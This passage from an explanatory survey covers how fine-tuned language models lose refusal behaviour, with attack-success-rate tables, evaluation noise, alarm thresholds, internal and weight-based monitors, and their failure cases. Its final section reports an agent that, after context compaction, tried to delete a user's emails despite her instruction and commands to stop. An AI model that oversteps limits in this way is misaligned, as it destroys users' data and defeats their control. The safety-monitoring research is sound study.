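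The hazard may also be easier to avoid in simulation than in the real world. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of real encounters but in only 2% of simulated ones, because the simulated mug is harder to tip. The chance that 59 probes show a failure falls from 95% to 70%, and the expected delay with sessions every 100,000 steps rises from 55,000 to about 94,000 steps. If the simulator leaves out whatever causes the failure, no number of probes will find it. A few supervised trials on the real robot, with the mug empty or made of plastic, would show whether the simulated failure rate is roughly right.

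A probe set that never changes gradually loses its value. The mug may move to a different shelf, the robot may get a new gripper, or the agent may start to approach the hazard from a direction that none of the stored states represent. Developers also see the results and make choices that favour agents that pass. New scenarios solve these problems but break the comparison with earlier sessions, since a higher cost could mean that the new scenarios are harder. The tester can restore the comparison by keeping the checkpoint from step 2 and running it on the new scenarios too. If the old checkpoint handles them safely and the current agent does not, training since then caused the failure.

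## Language models: safety tests after each round of fine-tuning

Testing whether a robot has forgotten a constraint requires a simulator that can recreate the hazard. For a language model, the hazard is usually a piece of text, so a tester can store a few hundred hazards and present them to a copy of the model whenever training pauses. Researchers have therefore been able to run an experiment that is missing for robots, in which they removed the hazard from training, continued training for different lengths of time, and measured how well the model still followed the constraint after each.

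A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a large body of text, then teach it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, a stage they call safety alignment. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve the model at one job, such as solving maths problems. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Despite the name, many of these tests simply state the harmful request in plain words.

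Here the hazard is a harmful request, and the constraint is that the model must refuse it. If each harmful request the model answers has a cost of 1, the attack success rate is the average cost per encounter with the hazard. When the fine-tuning data contain only maths problems, the model receives no harmful requests during training, so the training log shows rising accuracy whether or not the model would still refuse them. Screening the data may not help either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors that catch harmful examples can miss harmless ones that weaken safety.

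### Refusals after harmless training

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting across two tasks. The first is safety alignment, for which they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. The second is whatever a customer wants the model to learn, for which they used 5,000 school maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. After three passes over the customer's data, they tested the model on harmful requests from three test sets, and a separate model judged whether its answers were safe.

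The attack success rate was 66.0% after the maths problems, 46.4% after the programming tasks and 6.2% after the film reviews. The results tables give no rate for the aligned model before fine-tuning, but a version of the experiment in which the model also trained on stored refusals, equal to 5% of the customer's data, can serve as a baseline. In that version, the rate was 0.5% after both maths and programming and 0.7% after film reviews.

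A customer who looked only at task performance would have picked the unsafe model. The unprotected version solved 24.8% of the maths problems, compared with 22% for the protected one, and did slightly better on the other two tasks.

The film reviews and the maths problems gave hazard-free gaps of the same length, measured in examples and passes, but the attack success rates differed by a factor of ten. The length of a gap is therefore a poor predictor of how much the model forgets during it.

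One of the protective methods may offer a way to monitor forgetting without harmful requests. It kept the model's internal response to the customer's own data close to that of the aligned model, and the attack success rate stayed at 4.3% or below on all three tasks. In *NetHack*, by contrast, a policy tied to its old behaviour only in the states it currently visited had trouble keeping skills needed elsewhere. Drift on harmless text and drift on harmful requests may be more closely linked in language models. If so, a developer could track drift on harmless text as a warning sign, though Alssum and colleagues used it only to constrain training.

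A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. Alssum and colleagues checked for this with harmless prompts that sound harmful. In runs where the customer's data included some harmful examples, two protected versions had similar attack success rates after maths training, 2.3% and 2.7%, but the first refused 14.4% of the harmless prompts and the second refused 3.0%.

### Five, ten and twenty passes over the data

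Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tracked the loss of safety over longer fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three models that their developers had already aligned, using either maths problems or database query writing. The table gives the attack success rate after different numbers of passes over the data, and the score on the maths or database task before fine-tuning and after five passes.

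| Model | Training data | Before | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | Task score, before → 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 76.7 → 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Queries | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% | 26.4 → 98.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% | 28.5 → 51.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% | 12.8 → 85.6 |
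| Qwen 2.5 7B | Maths | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% | 70.6 → 80.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Queries | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% | 78.3 → 99.3 |

The attack success rate rose at every step in every row. With only two tasks, cost-based backward transfer is the later rate minus the first, so for Llama on queries it is 27 percentage points after five passes. The general-knowledge exam MMLU would not have revealed the loss of safety, because all three models scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher on it after five passes than before.

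The timing of the safety loss varied. On the query data, Llama's attack success rate rose by 43.5 points over twenty passes, and 27 of those points came by the first test, after five passes. Qwen on maths lost 2.4 points in the first five passes and 12.3 in the last ten. A developer who tested Qwen only once, after five passes, would have seen almost nothing wrong.

Comparing datasets by number of passes may also overstate the damage from the query data, because each pass over them involves many more updates. The query set has 77,577 training examples and the maths set 7,473. With the batch size of 64 that Zhang and colleagues used for their five-pass runs, five passes take about 6,100 updates on the queries and 580 on the maths problems. Even twenty passes over the maths problems take only about 2,300. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), another study of harmless fine-tuning, numbers its checkpoints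 by update, which makes it easier to compare datasets of different sizes.

Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Llama 3.1's rate was 7.6% after five passes over school maths problems, while the rate for Alssum and colleagues' Llama 2 was 66.0% after three passes. The two experiments differed in the model, the alignment training, the batch size, the test requests and the judge.

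The strength of the original alignment probably matters too, and a safety test before fine-tuning may not reveal it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), two models had similar scores for harmful answers before fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Afterwards, Llama 3 8B Instruct still scored 0.12, while the other model's score had risen from 0.09 to 0.83. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the second model's refusals depended on a small change added to its weights, which further training overrode.

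### The same model, different scores

Zhang and colleagues report two values for Qwen's attack success rate after five passes over the query data, 27.0% in one table and 21.8% in another. With a few hundred test requests, a gap of that size could arise by chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how large such differences can be.

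Researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets that left out safety questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control details such as the order of the examples, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including a control experiment, this produced 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint 440 harmful requests, and another model judged whether the checkpoint had fulfilled them.

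Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially in every case, but the size of the rise varied. In the most extreme example, a Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 after four passes of fine-tuning, depending on the seed. Scores also varied across repeated tests of the same unchanged model, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama refused a request for racist abuse in one test and complied in another.

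Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. At a temperature *T* above 0, it draws a token with probability proportional to *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *p* is the token's original probability. Suppose that the model can open its answer with either a refusal or an agreement, and that the opening decides the rest. If the refusal has probability *r*, the chance that the model complies is

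$$\frac{(1-r)^{1/T}}{r^{1/T}+(1-r)^{1/T}}$$

| Probability of the refusal | Complies at temperature 0 | Complies at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Never | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | Never | 4% |
| 0.60 | Never | 36% |
| 0.40 | Always | 64% |

At temperature 0, the probability of refusal could fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing any answer. A test at 0.7 would show part of the decline earlier, giving more warning. Fraser and colleagues found that the Llama models' average score was always higher at 0.7 than at 0, though the ranges across seeds overlapped. They found no clear effect for Mistral. In the simplified example, a higher temperature makes the model comply more often where it would usually refuse and less often where it would usually comply, and these effects may have cancelled out. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting available to users. A developer tracking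 forgetting also has to use the same settings each time, or a change of temperature could look like a lost constraint.

Results also depend on how answers are judged. *Safety Offset Learning* counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot", and also uses a score from a judge model. Fraser and colleagues used a judge to determine whether an answer fulfilled the request, but it could count a rambling, essentially harmless reply as fulfilment. Whereas a robot that can barely move looks safe because it never reaches the hazard, a language model that misunderstands a harmful request can look unsafe because it fails to refuse. Fraser and colleagues therefore also measured how toxic the answers to hate-speech requests were. For Llama, the rate of compliance rose with training, while average toxicity changed much less.

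In a control experiment, the Llama model answered the questions in both datasets and was then fine-tuned on its own answers. Its harmfulness scores were much lower than after fine-tuning on the human-written answers. Neither set of answers gave the model practice at refusing, so a lack of practice alone can't explain the difference. The model was already likely to produce answers like its own, so training on them probably changed its weights less.

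### Setting an alarm threshold

Suppose an aligned model answers 5% of harmful requests. A developer fine-tunes it in 20 rounds and tests it on 440 harmful requests after each round. If the model has forgotten nothing, it will answer an average of 22 requests per test, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The table compares three rules for raising an alarm, assuming all answers are independent.

| Alarm rule | False alarm somewhere in 20 tests | Detects a rise to 8% in one round | Detects a rise to 10% in one round |
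|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more answers | 68% | 84% | 99% |
| 37 or more answers | 3% | 40% | 88% |
| 30 or more answers, and again on 440 fresh requests | 6% | 71% | 98% |

The lowest threshold would usually stop training at least once because of a false alarm. Raising it to 37 removes most false alarms, but the test then misses more than half of the rises to 8%. Repeating the test after a first alarm removes nearly as many false alarms and detects many more of these rises. An unchanged model would need the second test in only about 6% of rounds.

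The developer also has to estimate the starting rate of 5%, and an error in that estimate affects every later comparison with it. Increasing the first test from 440 to 4,400 requests would cut its standard error from 1.0 to 0.3 percentage points. Noise also grows as refusals weaken. At an attack success rate of 50%, the standard error with 440 requests is 2.4 points, so a threshold based on the aligned model's noise is too tight for comparing later checkpoints with one another.

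If the developer reuses the same requests in every test, these figures are an upper limit on the noise, because a model that always answers some requests and never answers others gives the same total each time. At temperature 0, repeated tests of one model should agree almost exactly. But reusing the requests means the result covers only those 440, and the model may have begun to answer others.

A model that scores 0.82 is less safe than one that scores 0.73, even if the difference came from an unlucky seed, so the alarm is still correct. But the developer can't attribute the rise to the latest training data without repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds. Because results vary between seeds, a safety test on a trial run also doesn't show that a second run with the same recipe is safe.

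A single average can also hide a loss of safety on one kind of request. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, scored answers in 11 categories of harm and found that harmless fine-tuning weakened safety in several of them, to differing degrees. A separate threshold for each category would reveal this, but 440 requests split across 11 categories would leave only 40 in each.

Outside testers may not get the checkpoints they need. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, which saved checkpoints from only the last three of five training passes. The fine-tuned model scored lower on harmfulness than the original, and the training log included a safety evaluation. They infer that OpenAI had built safeguards into the process, although they could not separate the effect of the safeguards from that of fine-tuning. Partway through testing, OpenAI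 flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test requests, and they dropped ten questions from the remaining tests.

### Do internal signals warn earlier?

The calculation for temperature 0 shows why the probability of a refusal might give earlier warning than the model's answers do. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared an aligned model with its unaligned version on harmful requests and ranked tokens by how much more probable alignment had made them. The top ten included "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Raising the scores of the top 50 tokens in the unaligned model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of 50 random tokens had little effect, so the selected tokens help to produce refusals.

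Wang and colleagues then tracked the average probability of these tokens during fine-tuning. It fell together with the share of safe answers, so the two were correlated, but the probability did not visibly fall first. They plotted both only once per pass over the data, which is too infrequent to show a lead of a few hundred updates. The fine-tuning data were maths problems mixed with harmful examples, and the timing could be different when all the data are harmless. An average over many requests could also stay high while the refusal probability fell sharply for a few.

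*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. During standard fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how closely the activations matched the original model's refusal pattern fell from 0.91 to 0.63, while the attack success rate rose from 0.07 to 0.41.

Goel and colleagues use a small classifier that reads the activations of a frozen reference model and predicts, before any answer is generated, whether a training example will elicit a harmful response. Their method restricts training more tightly on risky batches and less on harmless ones. Because the reference model never changes, the classifier's predictions can't be used to detect forgetting in the model being trained. On a dataset of maths problems, the predicted risk should stay low throughout training, even if the model forgets a safety constraint.

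Another signal comes from the training updates and does apply to harmless data. It uses the check suggested by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, with a refusal as the stored example. The dot product of the model's gradient on the refusal and its gradient on the customer's task predicts how an update will change the error on the refusal, and a negative product means that the refusal will weaken. Zhang and colleagues found that the product was mostly negative for maths and programming data, though it fluctuated around zero from step to step. A single stored request with its refusal was enough to estimate the main direction of the safety gradient. When they removed the conflicting part of each update that had a negative product, Llama's attack success rate after five passes over the query data was 0.0% instead of 28.5%, and its task score was 98.0 instead of 98.3.

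This is good evidence that the conflict causes much of the safety loss. But Mistral's attack success rate fell from 23.6% before training to 4.2%, so the method also made some models safer, and preventing forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues used the product to correct updates. To use it as an alarm, a developer could add up the predicted changes and check whether the total rises before the attack success rate does. The product swings from step to step, so a single negative value is weak evidence of forgetting.

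Any of these signals also needs a threshold that works on a new model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an internal monitor on models that training had made broadly harmful and on models with harmless training. One version scored every dangerous Mistral checkpoint higher than every safe one, but its threshold was too low for that model, so it also flagged all 45 safe checkpoints. On Qwen, it ranked the checkpoints almost perfectly but flagged none of the eight dangerous ones.

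### What the weights reveal

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, ask whether an auditor can detect unsafe training from the weights alone, without running the model. Their method, TRACE, takes the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the original. It then describes this difference as a mixture of two reference patterns:

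$$\Delta W\approx\gamma_C\,\mu_C+\gamma_N\,\mu_N,\qquad s_H=\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N+\epsilon}$$

The pattern μ_C is the average change after training models to comply with harmful requests. The pattern μ_N is the average of the changes after training on refusals and after training on harmless tasks. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the score *s*_H approaches 1 when the change resembles those produced by harmful training.

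TRACE detects harmful training well. When 5% of the training examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests, TRACE ranked the resulting checkpoint above a harmless one 99.5% of the time. With 1% harmful examples, it did so 71.8% of the time. The size of the weight change was a much weaker sign of harmful training, because it also grew during harmless training.

TRACE does not measure the loss of refusals through harmless data, because its definition of "not harmful" includes harmless fine-tuning. A model that lost its refusals during maths training would probably get a low score, since its weights would have changed as they usually do in such training. In most of the harmless runs that Bao and colleagues followed, the score stayed flat or fell as training continued.

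The TRACE score correlated with the attack success rate over 300 checkpoints, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.93 in four model families. But these checkpoints included harmful, harmless and refusal training. When Bao and colleagues controlled for the kind and stage of training, the correlations fell to 0.52, 0.31, 0.30 and −0.18, so much of the original relationship came from the difference between harmful and other training. An auditor could use TRACE to find out what a model was trained to do, but would still have to send it harmful requests to learn whether it refuses them.

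### Instructions lost from the context

A language model can also lose a constraint while its weights stay the same, if the constraint was an instruction in its context, the text it is currently working from. When an agent's conversation grows too long, the software often replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described asking an agent to suggest emails to delete but to take no action until she told it to. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the instruction was lost in the process. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent tried to delete emails despite her repeated commands to stop. Compaction as the cause is her own explanation, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduced the effect in a controlled test, where an agent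 obeyed the same instruction before compaction and deleted emails without approval afterwards. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this loss from the tendency of models to neglect instructions that are still present in a long context. Task performance may not reveal the loss either. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth, while task scores barely changed. A safety test that repeats the instruction would miss the problem, so the software would have to check each summary for the user's rules before the agent acts on it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that extracting the rules in a separate step and pinning them in the context preserved most of them, whereas ordinary compaction kept 17% on average.
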